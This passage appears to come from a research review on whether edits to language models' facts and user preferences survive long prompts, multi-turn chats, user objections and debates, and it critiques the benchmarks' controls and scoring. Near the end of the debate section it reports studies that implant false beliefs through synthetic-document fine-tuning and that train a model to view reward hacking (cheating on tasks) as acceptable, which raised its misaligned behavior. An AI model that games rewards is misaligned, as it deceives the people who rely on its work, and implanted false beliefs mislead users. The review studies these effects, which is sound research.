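The accompanying theorem adds little support. It gives an upper limit on the error in each fact's correction. One part of that limit is the size of the correction multiplied by the fact's own weight, which is close to 1 when an edit works well. The limit is then at least about as large as the whole correction, which is the error that would remain with no edit.

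Qwen2.5 7B also doesn't fit the explanation well. All the methods were robust on it. EAMET lost 1.9% with 200 tokens of text, and MEMIT lost about twice that. Yet after 10,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, the total mismatch was higher on Qwen (18,498) than on LLaMA2 (11,506). With five tokens before each question, MEMIT succeeded on 90.1% of those edits on Qwen but only 25.0% on LLaMA2. The mismatch scores may not be comparable between models, but something else about Qwen seems to protect its edits.

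EAMET's advantage also nearly disappears on some newer models. In the same test with 10,000 edits, it scored 93.9% on Llama 3 8B, while MEMIT scored 93.8%. The Llama 2 results therefore overstate how much EAMET helps a typical later model.

### Rewriting a document around new facts

Unlike a question at the end of a passage, the prompts in DocMEdit, Zeng and colleagues' dataset of Wikipedia introductions, don't specify what the model has to recall. After a weight edit, the prompt contains one worked example, the old document and the words "Updated version:", but none of the new facts. Methods that put facts in the prompt retrieve up to five and place them after the document.

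One document is a single sentence about the Belle Bay Formation, a body of rock in Newfoundland. The correct update adds that another formation lies on top of part of it. An unedited Llama 2 instead added several unsupported statements about the local geology, with a page reference, so errors on this task don't always come from editing.

The documents are also shorter than their reported lengths suggest, because the average of 1,535.5 for the input and expected output together is probably in characters. Zeng and colleagues list an average answer length of 6.65 for CounterFact, whose answers are usually one or two words. They also tested GPT-2 XL, which accepts only 1,024 tokens, so an average of 1,535 tokens would not have fitted.

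On that reading, the average item has about 250 words, counting both versions of the document. Documents in the shortest group have up to 512 characters, or about 85 words, and those in the next group have up to about 170 words. Weight edits did harm even in the shortest group, so the failures begin at lengths that Llama 2 can easily process. Only 12% of the documents are in that group.

The results by length use a questionable measure, the share of changed names that are correct in the rewrite. GPT-J scored 35.0 on it after fine-tuning, more than with any other method, but kept only 1.5% of the names that should have stayed. If the measure counts deletions as changes, a model that drops almost every name gets credit for each one that Wikipedia's editors also removed.

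### Is the edit or the model at fault?

The names that should have stayed show more clearly how editing affects a rewrite. An unedited model can copy them without knowing any new facts, so its score is a fair baseline. The table shows the percentage of these names kept.

| Model | No edit | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | IKE | SKEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 52.9 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 26.2 | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 | 55.4 | 39.2 | 34.9 | 35.8 | 49.2 |
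| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.8 | – | – | 92.4 | 88.6 |

Unedited, Llama 2 loses nearly half the names, while DeepSeek-V3 loses about a ninth. Much of the failure therefore comes from the smaller model itself. Weight edits cause more names to be lost, and far more on GPT-J. On Llama 2, IKE causes about as much loss as MEMIT, so extra text in the prompt can also disrupt the copying. But only the weight edits made the writing less coherent. Human readers rated the unedited Llama 2's coherence at 1.05 out of 2, compared with 0.60 after fine-tuning, 0.62 after MEMIT and about 1.0 with either prompt method.

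SKEME is a better baseline for the new facts than an unedited model, which has never received them. Every fact SKEME retrieved was relevant, and it found 93% of the facts needed. With SKEME, Llama 2 still scored only 23.9 for including the new facts, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.5. Llama 2's weakness could therefore explain much of why its scores are low, but it can't explain why they were even lower with fine-tuning (7.2) and MEMIT (2.5).

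MEMIT's edits may have failed before the model started writing. The average fact in DocMEdit has about 224 characters, or roughly 50 tokens, and Jiang and colleagues found that MEMIT did much worse with targets longer than about 30 tokens. Zeng and colleagues also used the document's title as the subject of every edit, although many of the facts come from sentences about something else. Asking the model a plain question about each fact before the rewrite would have shown whether it had learned the fact.

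The number of edits may be another cause. In a follow-up test, Zeng and colleagues started from documents dated April 2022 and applied two rounds of updates, some of which contradicted each other. The score for including new facts fell from 7.2 to 6.2 for fine-tuning and from 23.9 to 19.6 for SKEME. They attribute the decline in weight-editing methods to too many successive edits. If the main test also added edits to the same copy of the model, some of the damage in that test was unrelated to document length.

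The error counts don't settle the question, because they combine all models and methods. Besides the unsupported additions and ignored updates, 7.7% of the errors were needless changes of style and 5.3% were misunderstandings. In one misunderstanding, the new fact placed the Norwegian municipality of Aremark in Østfold county, and the model replaced the sentence about Aremark with one about Østfold. An unsupported addition could come from a damaged edit or from a habit the model already had, as the Belle Bay example shows.

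### From hundreds of tokens to thousands

All these inputs are short. Ma and colleagues' longest passages have about 600 words, and Dai and colleagues stopped at 200 tokens, about 5% of the 4,096 that Llama 2 accepts. Many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and 200 tokens would fill 0.1% of a 200,000-token window.

The results aren't enough to reliably predict what happens to a weight edit after several thousand tokens. In Ma and colleagues' test, about 300 extra words lowered MEMIT's score on CounterFact by 1.3 points. In Dai and colleagues' tests on LLaMA2, going from 50 to 200 tokens lowered MEMIT's score by about 11 points. The number of edits could explain the difference, since a single edit has no others to mix with.

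The position of the added text could matter too. Ma and colleagues put it before a passage that already named the subject, so the words nearest the question stayed the same, while Dai and colleagues put it directly before the question. If text near the question causes most of the failures, a weight edit's accuracy might drop a lot over the first few hundred tokens of added text and little after that. If the amount of text also matters, accuracy would keep dropping. Testing one edit with 200, 2,000 and 20,000 tokens of unrelated text directly before the question would help separate these explanations, provided that an unedited model answered the same questions.

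## Conversations that keep returning to the edited fact

In a live chat, the user can respond to what an edited model has just written. If the user keeps asking about the edited fact, the conversation gets longer, related facts come up, and the user may start to object to the new answer. Any of these could make the model return to its old answer, and most experiments combine at least two of them.

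### Fifty chats with an edited model

Besides their tests with long passages, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 play the user in live chats with edited models. They used MEMIT to edit false facts from MQuAKE, a standard set of edits, into Llama 2 7B chat, and studied 50 edits that had worked.

GPT-4 was given the edit but had to act like an ordinary user. Its instructions use the example of an edit that changes Jordan from a basketball player to a baseball player. GPT-4 should first ask what Jordan is famous for, then ask questions whose answer is Jordan, such as "Have you heard of the king of basketball?", and finally ask which of the two sports he played. Each chat could last up to five turns.

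Human annotators who read the chats found that in 38% of them (19 chats), the model gave the new answer, later denied it and returned to the old one. In another 22% (11 chats), it took back the new answer and settled on neither. With so few chats, the true rate of return to the old answer could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%.

One edit changed a model's answer about who wrote *Misery* from Stephen King to Richard Dawkins. The edited model first named Dawkins. When the conversation turned to his profession, the model correctly said he is a biologist. It then denied its earlier answer about the book and named King.

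Ma and colleagues explain such cases by overlapping scopes. They propose that every edited fact k₁ has some unedited neighbor k₂ for which

S(k₁) ∩ S(k₂) ≠ ∅,

where S(k) is the set of inputs that a fact bears on. A question about whether a biologist wrote *Misery* would fall in the overlap. The edit implies that one did, while much of what the model knows about the novel and about Dawkins implies the opposite. On this account, the old answer is still in the weights and related facts lead back to it.

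The *Misery* chat fits this account, but the experiment doesn't test it, because GPT-4 steered every chat toward related facts. Some of the reversions may also have a simpler explanation. If GPT-4 followed its instructions, its last question included both the old answer and the new one, so the model could pick the old answer without recalling anything about Dawkins. Gu and colleagues found that edited models often fail to choose the new answer when the old one is also an option. Questions like the one about the king of basketball also hint at the old answer.

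The results don't show when the reversions happened. Ma and colleagues report one verdict per chat, so a model that reverted on the second turn counts the same as one that lasted until the fifth.

### What an unedited model would have done

Ma and colleagues report only one unedited run, a repeat of the *Misery* conversation. In it, Llama 2 kept to the correct author when the user expressed doubt. This suggests the edit made the model's answer less stable, but one case can't provide a baseline for the other 49.

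A proper control would have GPT-4 question an unedited model about a true fact in the same way, ending with a choice between the truth and a false alternative. Without this control, much of the 38% could come from a general tendency of models to change their answers when questioned.

The missing control matters even more for hallucinations. The annotators found obvious ones in 78% of the chats, and only four of the 50 chats had neither a hallucination nor any confusion about the edited fact. One model wrote that nuclear power plants had influenced Southern hip hop, and another described the actress Ellie Kemper as a fictional character. But a small model from 2023 also hallucinates without any editing, and there is no count for the unedited model to compare with.

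The annotation rules probably also raise the figure, because they count untrue statements about the edited fact as hallucinations. A model that kept repeating the false claim that Dawkins wrote *Misery*, and added a plausible date or motive, would count as hallucinating even though its edit had lasted.

### Recalling the evidence before answering

Related facts can make an edited model return to its old answer within a single reply. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, using the documented positions of politicians and other public figures. Their benchmark, Factual Opinion Editing with Evidence, contains 2,178 positions held by 261 people on 19 types of issue. Each edit reverses one position, for example by making the model say that Kamala Harris opposes higher taxes on the wealthy.

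These facts are better for testing reversion than most of those in CounterFact. Cao and colleagues removed positions that the unedited models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, could not identify in a multiple-choice question, so the models usually had an old answer to return to. A position also comes with supporting speeches and votes, which models tend to mention without prompting.

GPT-4.1 graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 2. An answer scores 0 if it doesn't clearly state the new position. It scores 2 if it states the position and backs it with consistent evidence attributed to a source, even an invented one. It scores 1 if it states the position with no evidence, but also if it states the position and gives evidence that is unsourced or contradicts it.

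An answer from Mistral after a ROME edit is an example of the second case. It first says that Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, then calls this "a bit misleading" and describes a bill to ban assault weapons. Many readers would take this as a retraction, but the answer gets the same score as one that plainly states the new position. The average scores therefore can't show how often models contradicted themselves.

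Cao and colleagues tested eight methods. Three of them add a vector to the model's internal states as it runs instead of changing its weights, and scored no higher than 0.54 on direct questions. The table shows the other five on Llama 3.1. Two extra rows show "evidence-aligned" versions of ROME and FT-M. These versions edit the model once, have it write evidence for the new position, and then edit the original model to give both the position and the evidence in its answer. The first and last columns of figures use the 0-to-2 scale.

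| Method | Direct question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after analyzing the evidence | After one objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.00 | 81.7% | 9.1% | 0.48 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 60.6% | 1.0% | 0.86 |
| AdaLoRA | 1.00 | 57.4% | 3.5% | 0.89 |
| DPO | 0.75 | 46.5% | 28.2% | 0.53 |
| ROME | 0.99 | 94.5% | 33.0% | 0.91 |
| ROME, evidence-aligned | 1.64 | 81.0% | 73.1% | 1.21 |
| FT-M, evidence-aligned | 1.90 | 85.9% | 70.8% | 0.67 |

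(DPO is a form of fine-tuning that trains the model to prefer one answer, here the new position, over another.)

The two multiple-choice columns offer the best evidence about related facts, although both tests ask only one question in one turn and no user objects. When the model has to analyze the evidence before answering, ROME's success falls from 94.5% to 33.0% and FT-M's from 81.7% to 9.1%. A likely reason is that the model recalls real votes and speeches, which support the old position.

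The drop is somewhat inflated because the second test is also stricter. An answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that the analysis supports the new position with attributed evidence, so a model can choose correctly and still fail.

Asking for the evidence after the answer had the opposite effect. Cao and colleagues told models edited with ROME to answer directly and then give evidence that supported their answer. Llama 3.1's score on direct questions rose from 0.99 to 1.91, so at least 91% of its answers must have received full marks. The request for *supporting* evidence explains some of this increase, but the order probably matters too, because a model that has already written the new position can invent evidence to match it.

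### A single objection

An objection can also undo an edit in a short exchange. Ma and colleagues tested this with a single prompt that gives the new answer, challenges it and asks again. In one version, the user insists that the right answer is "something else". In the other, the user gives the old answer, and a scripted apology follows in which the model agrees.

With Llama 2 7B and CounterFact, these challenges reduced edit success from nearly 100% to 24.2% for MEMIT, 16.9% for ROME and 1.3% for IKE. IKE's outputs contained the old answer in 49.3% of cases, close to the 49.1% for Knowledge Neurons, whose edits barely work. The challenge therefore cancelled IKE's prompt edit almost completely.

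For comparison, MEMIT succeeded in 81.6% of cases after a scripted dialogue about the subject. But weight edits sometimes hold up better after a challenge than after a dialogue. On zsRE, MEMIT succeeded in 47.3% of cases after a challenge and 31.0% after a dialogue. On the larger Llama 2 13B with CounterFact, the figures were 58.7% and 51.8%. IKE did far worse after a challenge than after a dialogue on both sets of questions.

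The test is heavily biased toward failure, since one version of the prompt rules out the new answer and the other has the model concede before it replies. Ma and colleagues also had the ROME-edited model extract the underlying question before answering it, which raised success after a challenge from 16.9% to 75.5%. The weights were the same and the challenge was still in the input, so the challenge had suppressed the new answer without erasing it.

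Ma and colleagues' prompts demand a correction, but Cao and colleagues used a gentler objection. Their user says that Harris is well known for supporting higher taxes on the wealthy and asks why the model suggests that she opposes them. ROME's score on Llama 3.1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.91, while FT-M's fell from 1.00 to 0.48. The user's question repeats the new position and assumes that the model holds it, which may help the model keep it.

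Some of the apparent resistance to objections is also a side effect of imprecise editing. AdaLoRA's score fell only from 1.00 to 0.89 after the objection, but the edit also reduced the score for other politicians' true positions on the same issue from 1.74 to 0.00. A model that gives the new position for almost everyone may well repeat it after an objection, which is little evidence that it has retained a fact about Harris in particular.

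### Three turns with two objections

Cao and colleagues then extended the objection into a conversation. The user asks about the position in the first turn, objects in the second, and repeats the objection in different words in the third. They ran this test on 200 examples with the two evidence-aligned editors.

The next table gives the scores for each turn. The first column of figures comes from the full benchmark, where the user's first message is the objection.

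| Model | Editor | Objection with no earlier turn | Turn 1: question | Turn 2: objection | Turn 3: second objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ROME | 1.21 | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FT-M | 0.67 | 1.92 | 0.31 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | ROME | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | FT-M | 0.65 | 1.92 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

Llama 3.1 showed almost no trace of the new position by the third turn. Mistral's results are harder to interpret because a falling score can mean either that the model dropped the position or that it stopped giving evidence. The second-turn mean of 1.09 is possible even if every answer kept the new position. The third-turn mean of 0.57 implies that between 29% and 57% of the answers kept it.

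Cao and colleagues conclude that the decline grows with the number of turns. But every turn after the first contains an objection, so their design can't separate the effect of more turns from the effect of more objections. They suggest two causes. One is that the edits were made with single questions. The other, that language models tend to give in to insistent users, has nothing to do with distance.

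Comparing the second turn with the isolated objection roughly shows the effect of an earlier turn. On Llama 3.1, scores were about half as high when the question and the model's first answer came before the objection. On Mistral, ROME's score hardly changed and FT-M's rose from 0.65 to 1.01. The two sets of examples differ in size, and their wording may differ slightly, but the comparison doesn't show consistent harm from an extra turn.

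If the model concedes on the second turn, its concession is part of the input on the third, where the user still asks why it is "now suggesting" the new position. A sensible reply is that it no longer does, and this scores 0. A concession on the second turn therefore makes another zero very likely on the third, even if the third turn adds no new pressure.

A better test would give every conversation the same number of turns and the same final question, but vary the second turn. In one group the user would object, in another the user would ask about a related vote, and in a third the user would ask about something unrelated. As a control, an unedited model would have to defend true claims against a user who insisted on false ones.

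### Debates over four turns

Facts taught by training on many documents held up much better. In the experiments described earlier, Slocum and colleagues taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts through a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit or synthetic document fine-tuning. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then argued with the edited model for four turns, pointing out contradictions that followed from the false fact and trying to convince the edited model that the fact was wrong.

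Models trained on documents kept most of their false facts and often tried to persuade the other model, while prompted models often gave theirs up. AlphaEdit also did badly, but it had often failed to teach the whole story before the debate, so its result is weak evidence about decline during a debate.

How well training worked depended heavily on the fact being edited. Slocum and colleagues classed nine of the 24 facts as egregious, including the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and document training was less reliable for some of these. The other 15 were subtle technical errors or false accounts of recent events. Across most of the paper's tests, the unedited model's probability for the false version explained about 60% of the variation in how well training worked (r² near 0.6).

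One of the false facts concerns a 2022 referendum in Kansas. Voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution, but the edited models learned that it had passed by 52% to 48%. Claude asked how such a narrow win could have immediate legal effects. The model trained on documents replied that high rural turnout had offset opposition in the suburbs and that the amendment had triggered a ban already on the books. In later turns, it conceded that the matter was complex but never acknowledged that the amendment had failed.

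The prompted model defended the result at first. In its third reply, it apologized for a narrative that might not "entirely add up" but still maintained that the amendment had passed. By the fourth, it was calling the outcome a "supposed victory", though it never gave the true result. The grading rules discard ambiguous replies, so partial retreats like this one may not show up in the scores.

The two debates also differed in how hard Claude challenged the edited fact. It told the prompted model that the true outcome might have been different. With the model trained on documents, it mostly questioned whether a narrow victory could have such large consequences, which assumes the victory happened. A debater that adapts to each reply makes the conversation realistic but doesn't put every model under the same pressure.

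The experiment also does not isolate the number of turns, because the debates combine four turns with repeated objections and a steady supply of related facts. It does show that an edit can survive this combination. A plausible reason is that the training documents contain background, causes and consequences, so the model has related facts that support the new answer. After a MEMIT edit, nearly all the related facts still support the old one. The evidence-aligned edits of Cao and colleagues fit this explanation, since they add a few supporting claims and do much better when the model has to analyze the evidence first. However, they still collapse after two objections on Llama 3.1, so a little invented evidence is not enough. The two studies are also unsafe to compare directly because their models differ greatly in size (8 billion and 70 billion weights).

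Detailed evidence weakened edits made through document training. When Slocum and colleagues placed the edited model in a simulated web search that returned a full account of the true events, its belief in the false version fell substantially. They also gave the unedited model a detailed account of the false events, and for most types of fact it moved toward the false version about as far as the edited model had moved toward the truth. This suggests that much of the loss came from the model's general tendency to accept what it reads. The other experiments lack this kind of control.

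Surviving a debate also shows less than it may seem to. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (earning a reward by exploiting flaws in a task without doing it properly) as acceptable. In the same kind of debate, the trained model defended this view far more often than the original model did.

Jose and Stastny then trained the model on coding tasks that it could cheat on. If it had fully absorbed the view, learning to cheat should not have made it behave badly elsewhere. A prompt with the same message did prevent this, but training on the documents did not. Models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misaligned behavior after learning to cheat, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without them. The documents taught a value judgment rather than a simple fact, but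 the model could evidently defend a claim in conversation without applying it as intended when it learned something new.

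## Ten turns of unrelated conversation

Weight edits seem to survive ten turns of unrelated chat, while a preference stated only at the start of the chat soon stops affecting the answers. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared the two turn by turn. But other tests suggest that prompted models can still find the preference after ten turns and don't use it. The scoring may also have favored the edits.

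### How a preference becomes an edit

Huang and colleagues write a user's preference in the same form as a fact, with a subject, a relation and a new answer. In one example, a user with a severe peanut allergy asks for authentic Thai restaurants. The edit's subject is "restaurants" and its new answer is "peanut-free". Neither identifies the user, so the edit would affect anyone who used that copy of the model.

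The preferences come from PrefEval, a benchmark that Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*. It pairs 1,000 preferences with questions on 20 everyday topics, such as travel and shopping. A generic answer to each question would probably violate its paired preference. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans.

The filler comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and language models. In PrefEval, ten turns of it come to about 3,000 tokens, compared with the 200 tokens of unrelated text that Dai and colleagues put before their questions.

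The prompted model receives the preference, then the filler, then the question. The edited model receives only the filler and the question, so the preference can come only from its weights.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then reads the preference, the question and the answer. It is instructed to say "Yes" if the answer "in any way" indicates awareness of the preference, and "No" otherwise. The acknowledgement rate is the share of "Yes" verdicts.

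Huang and colleagues ran this test on Olmo 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, comparing three weight edits (FT-M, ROME and LoRA) with a plain prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt. The edited models kept a high acknowledgement rate through all ten turns, while the prompted models' rate fell below 20% by the eighth.

ROME's result is surprising because about 300 words on the edited subject nearly halved its success in Ma and colleagues' test. One likely reason for the difference is that the unrelated conversation here contains no clues to an old answer. An unedited model also stores nothing about this user's diet, so there is no old answer in the usual sense. The model's usual restaurant recommendations do compete with the edit, but a response can include them and still pass if it mentions peanuts. The test therefore shows that an added association can survive unrelated text, but not that a changed fact would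 avoid reverting to the old one.

The final question was probably the same one used to make the edit, since the example record contains only one question. If so, the test varies the distance between the edit and the question but not the question's wording.

### Stated preferences that models stop using

In PrefEval's own results, models' accuracy at following a stated preference without help fell from about 80% to below 30% after five filler turns, and most models were below 10% after ten. The next table gives accuracy after ten turns on questions about restaurants for travelers, taken from the benchmark's leaderboard as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. The reminder is a sentence before the final question that asks the model to consider the user's earlier preference without repeating it.

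| Model | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 3% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11% | 37% |

A reminder can't help a model that has no access to the preference. For most of these models, then, the main problem at ten turns is that they don't apply what they have read. (At 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder still worked for o1-preview but mostly failed for the others tested.)

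Another result supports this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues scattered preferences on other topics through the conversation, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the first preference more often, even though the same number of turns separated it from the question. They suggest that the extra preferences lead the model to treat all the preferences as constraints on its answers. Even adding a preference that contradicted the one being tested improved the score, although in that experiment the contradictory preference came first.

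Retrieval helped most models more than a reminder did. It used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors that can be compared, to find the five earlier exchanges most similar to the question, and copied them into the prompt. This puts the preference close to the question again if the exchange containing it is among the five.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version in which only one of four options fits the preference. Without help, the six models scored 85–95% with about 200 tokens of input and 42–74% with 3,000. Retrieval raised the range at 3,000 tokens to 80–97%.

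The multiple-choice scores probably overstate how much models retain. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, point out that the right option can stand out. If a user dislikes seafood and three of the four restaurants serve it, a model may pick the fourth only because it differs from the rest. When they asked about one option at a time, scores were lower relative to chance.

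Changing the weights can also teach a model to follow stated preferences in general. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 80% of PrefEval's topics, with up to ten filler turns between each preference and its question. On the remaining topics, the fine-tuned model followed preferences better than the original model did with retrieval. The training also helped in conversations with 70 filler turns. Each user's preference must still appear in the conversation, but the model doesn't need a separate edit for each user.

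The ten-turn comparison includes neither a reminder nor retrieval. Huang and colleagues left out retrieval because their dataset was small and had no suitable collection of documents to search. But PrefEval's retrieval method searches the conversation itself, which contains both the preference and the filler. Huang and colleagues also cite PrefEval as evidence that retrieval weakens over many turns, as other prompting methods do. Retrieval does lose accuracy in very long conversations, but at 3,000 tokens it recovered most of the loss in the multiple-choice test. Their results therefore show only that editing works better than stating a preference once to a small model.

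### Mentioning a preference and following it

An answer can acknowledge a preference and still violate it. For a user with a peanut allergy, an edited model might label a list "peanut-free Thai restaurants" and then recommend dishes topped with crushed peanuts. The judge in the ten-turn test would have to count this as a success, because the answer shows awareness of the allergy.

PrefEval's original scoring catches such cases. Four checks determine whether an answer violates the preference, acknowledges it, invents a different one, and gives useful help. An answer that acknowledges the right preference and then violates it counts as an "inconsistency violation". Zhao and colleagues reviewed 200 of the automatic evaluations by hand and found errors in 5%.

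Inconsistency violations became more common when reminders and other methods made models more aware of the preference. A model can therefore acknowledge a preference and still violate it, so the edited models' compliance rate could be well below their acknowledgement rate. The ten-turn test could also underrate prompted models. A model that recommends only suitable restaurants without mentioning the allergy passes PrefEval's checks if its answer is helpful, but the ten-turn test's judge might mark it as unaware.

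A model could also score well by bringing up the preference everywhere. An edit that links "restaurants" to "peanut-free" may affect answers to questions about restaurant wages or a friend who has no allergies. Every question in the ten-turn test calls for the preference, so the test can't detect this overuse.

Memory systems that add stored facts about a user to the prompt do make models bring up those facts in unrelated conversations. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on questions unrelated to the user's profile. On a scale where 100 means no unnecessary personal references, Qwen3 8B scored 100 without memory and between 27 and 71 with it, depending on the memory system. Some systems retrieved facts even when none were relevant, and the models then paid more attention to those facts than to the question. A weight edit has no retrieval step, so it might cause more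 or less of this behavior.

Huang and colleagues tested for general damage with questions on general knowledge, mathematics and logical inference. Accuracy barely changed. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 62.0% on mathematics before editing and 61.5% after ROME. The edits therefore probably didn't disrupt every answer, but these questions are too unrelated to the edited subjects to show unwanted mentions. The table's caption refers to "Behavior Editing", the topic of an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, so these figures may not come from preference edits.

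The test also lacks an unedited control model that is given the filler and the question but not the preference. That model might still advise travelers to mention any allergies, and a lenient judge could count this as awareness of the preference.

### When the user words the question differently

In a separate test without filler, rewording the question hurt ROME's results far more than ten turns of chat apparently had. Huang and colleagues built User Preference Question Answering (UPQA), a set of short questions about more than 1,000 attributes of invented people. For a user who loves riding a bike, the direct question is "What's my hobby?" and the answer is "cycling". A reworded version asks what the user enjoys doing in their free time. An implicit one asks for a good way to stay active and get around town.

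The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 UPQA preferences for the two models in the ten-turn test. The last row shows the prompt edit.

| Method | Olmo 2, direct | Olmo 2, reworded | Olmo 2, implicit | Qwen3, direct | Qwen3, reworded | Qwen3, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 100.0 | 82.7 | 54.3 |
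| ROME | 100.0 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 100.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| GRACE | 87.7 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 100.0 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Prompt | 63.3 | 74.3 | 3.0 | 29.7 | 80.3 | 5.0 |

ROME attaches its correction to the subject, here "hobby", and the reworded question doesn't contain that word. The missing word can't be the whole explanation, because ROME also did badly on requests for product recommendations, such as "Any gear I should buy for my hobby?", which does contain it.

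The ten-turn result for ROME may therefore depend on repeating the edited question. Users rarely do that, and in a chat they are especially likely to ask indirectly. FT-M is the only method in the table that does well on all three kinds of question with both models. It is also the fastest, at about 0.2 seconds per edit.

The prompt's scores look too low to be a fair baseline. With the preference in the prompt and no filler, Qwen3 correctly answered only 29.7% of the direct questions but 80.3% of the reworded ones. It scored 5% on implicit questions, the same as GRACE, which had almost no effect beyond the exact edited question. A model that has just read that the user loves cycling should often be able to suggest it as a way to get around town. Either the prompt was poorly designed or the scoring missed good answers. UPQA's scoring is based mainly on matching the expected word or phrase,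 with Claude as a fallback, and this favors models trained to produce exactly that phrase.

### Editing with synonyms

To make edits less dependent on wording, Huang and colleagues replace each subject and answer with a cluster of up to nine similar terms. For example, they add "pastime" and "recreation" to "hobby", and "biking" and "bike riding" to "cycling". A cluster of one is an ordinary edit. With a cluster of three, the edit uses three versions of the same preference, so more of the words a user might choose lead to the new answer.

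Success on reworded and implicit questions rose with cluster size, but most of the gain came with the first three terms. These results come from single questions, so they don't show whether clusters also help after a long conversation.

Training on the clusters may also spread an edit too widely. In the published example for cycling, eight of the nine questions are about "your" pastime or interest, and one is about "my" hobby. Training on this cluster could teach the model to claim cycling as its own hobby or to mention it whenever anyone's leisure comes up, and UPQA doesn't test for either error.

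### A comparison with retrieval, and stronger models

A later study, *PersonaEdit* (Huang, Chen and Yen, 2026), makes the missing comparison with retrieval, but only for single questions. It used survey answers from 30 people to predict how each would answer other questions. Editing 200 answers per person into Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy from 33.4% to 44.7%. Giving the unedited model the person's demographic details and three relevant earlier answers in the prompt raised it to 44.6%. Combining the edits with this prompt gave 47.0%.

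The near tie suggests that editing has no large advantage over a good prompt when the question comes right after the information. Whether editing gains an advantage over ten turns depends on how well retrieval keeps working. Huang, Chen and Yen mention forgetting over many turns as a reason to prefer edits, but they cite the earlier ten-turn experiment and did not test this themselves.

Using a stronger model helped more than editing did. GPT-5.4, with the same details and retrieved answers in its prompt, reached 51.5% with no edits. Stronger models also keep following prompted instructions for longer. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), GPT-5 averaged 14.1 fully successful turns, compared with about six for mid-tier models and 3.9 for Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest. That paper tested instructions rather than preferences, but the gap between models is a good reason not to assume that prompts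 that fail by the eighth turn in models with 7 or 8 billion weights would fail as early in larger ones.

Distance is still a problem for newer models. Guo and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with conversation histories of 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. Performance generally fell as the history grew and when users only hinted at their preferences. Their scoring would also suit edited models because it separates awareness of the preference, agreement with it and answer quality, each rated from 1 to 5.

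## Updated facts placed far back in a long prompt

When a user corrects something said earlier, the prompt contains both versions of the fact, and the model has to use the later one. It may fail to find the new statement, use the old one, or ignore both and answer from its weights. If the old statement matches what the model learned in training, the last two errors produce the same wrong answer, so accuracy alone doesn't show which occurred.

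### Lists of numbered facts

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) introduced the main test of this kind, FactConsolidation, in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. It is part of MemoryAgentBench, their benchmark for systems that have to remember long interactions. They built it from MQuAKE, the set of edits that Ma and colleagues used in their live chats. Each edit supplies a true fact and a false replacement. All the facts go into one numbered list, where each replacement has a higher number than the fact it replaces. In the prompt, they tell the model that higher numbers are newer and that it should answer from the list, not from real-world knowledge. Each replacement is therefore a prompt edit that competes with the old answer both in the prompt and in the model's weights.

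The four lists contain 455, 2,310, 4,580 and 18,332 facts (about 6,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 262,000 tokens). Each has 100 single-hop questions, which need one fact, and 100 multi-hop questions, which need several. An answer can have at most ten tokens and passes if it contains the expected name, so it would pass even if the model later retracted it.

One single-hop question is who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. An early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author, and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the right answer is Kyd.

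A multi-hop question from the longest list asks where the sport played by Christian Abbiati comes from. Abbiati was a football goalkeeper, but in the latest statements he is a cornerback, cornerbacks play field hockey, and field hockey comes from the Philippines. The question mentions neither cornerbacks nor field hockey, so the model has to use each fact to find the next, and a single outdated fact can lead it to the wrong country.

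The table gives Hu and colleagues' results as percentages, with single-hop accuracy first and multi-hop accuracy second. Mem0 is a memory system that extracts facts from text and can update or delete them.

| System | 6K | 32K | 64K | 262K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 / 28 | 88 / 10 | 85 / 13 | 60 / 5 |
| o4-mini | 100 / 80 | 61 / 14 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | 82 / 7 | 72 / 9 | 36 / 5 |
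| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 46 / 2 | 45 / 2 | 43 / 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | – | – | – | 78 / 28 |
| Mem0 | – | 22 / 3 | 8 / 2 | 18 / 2 |

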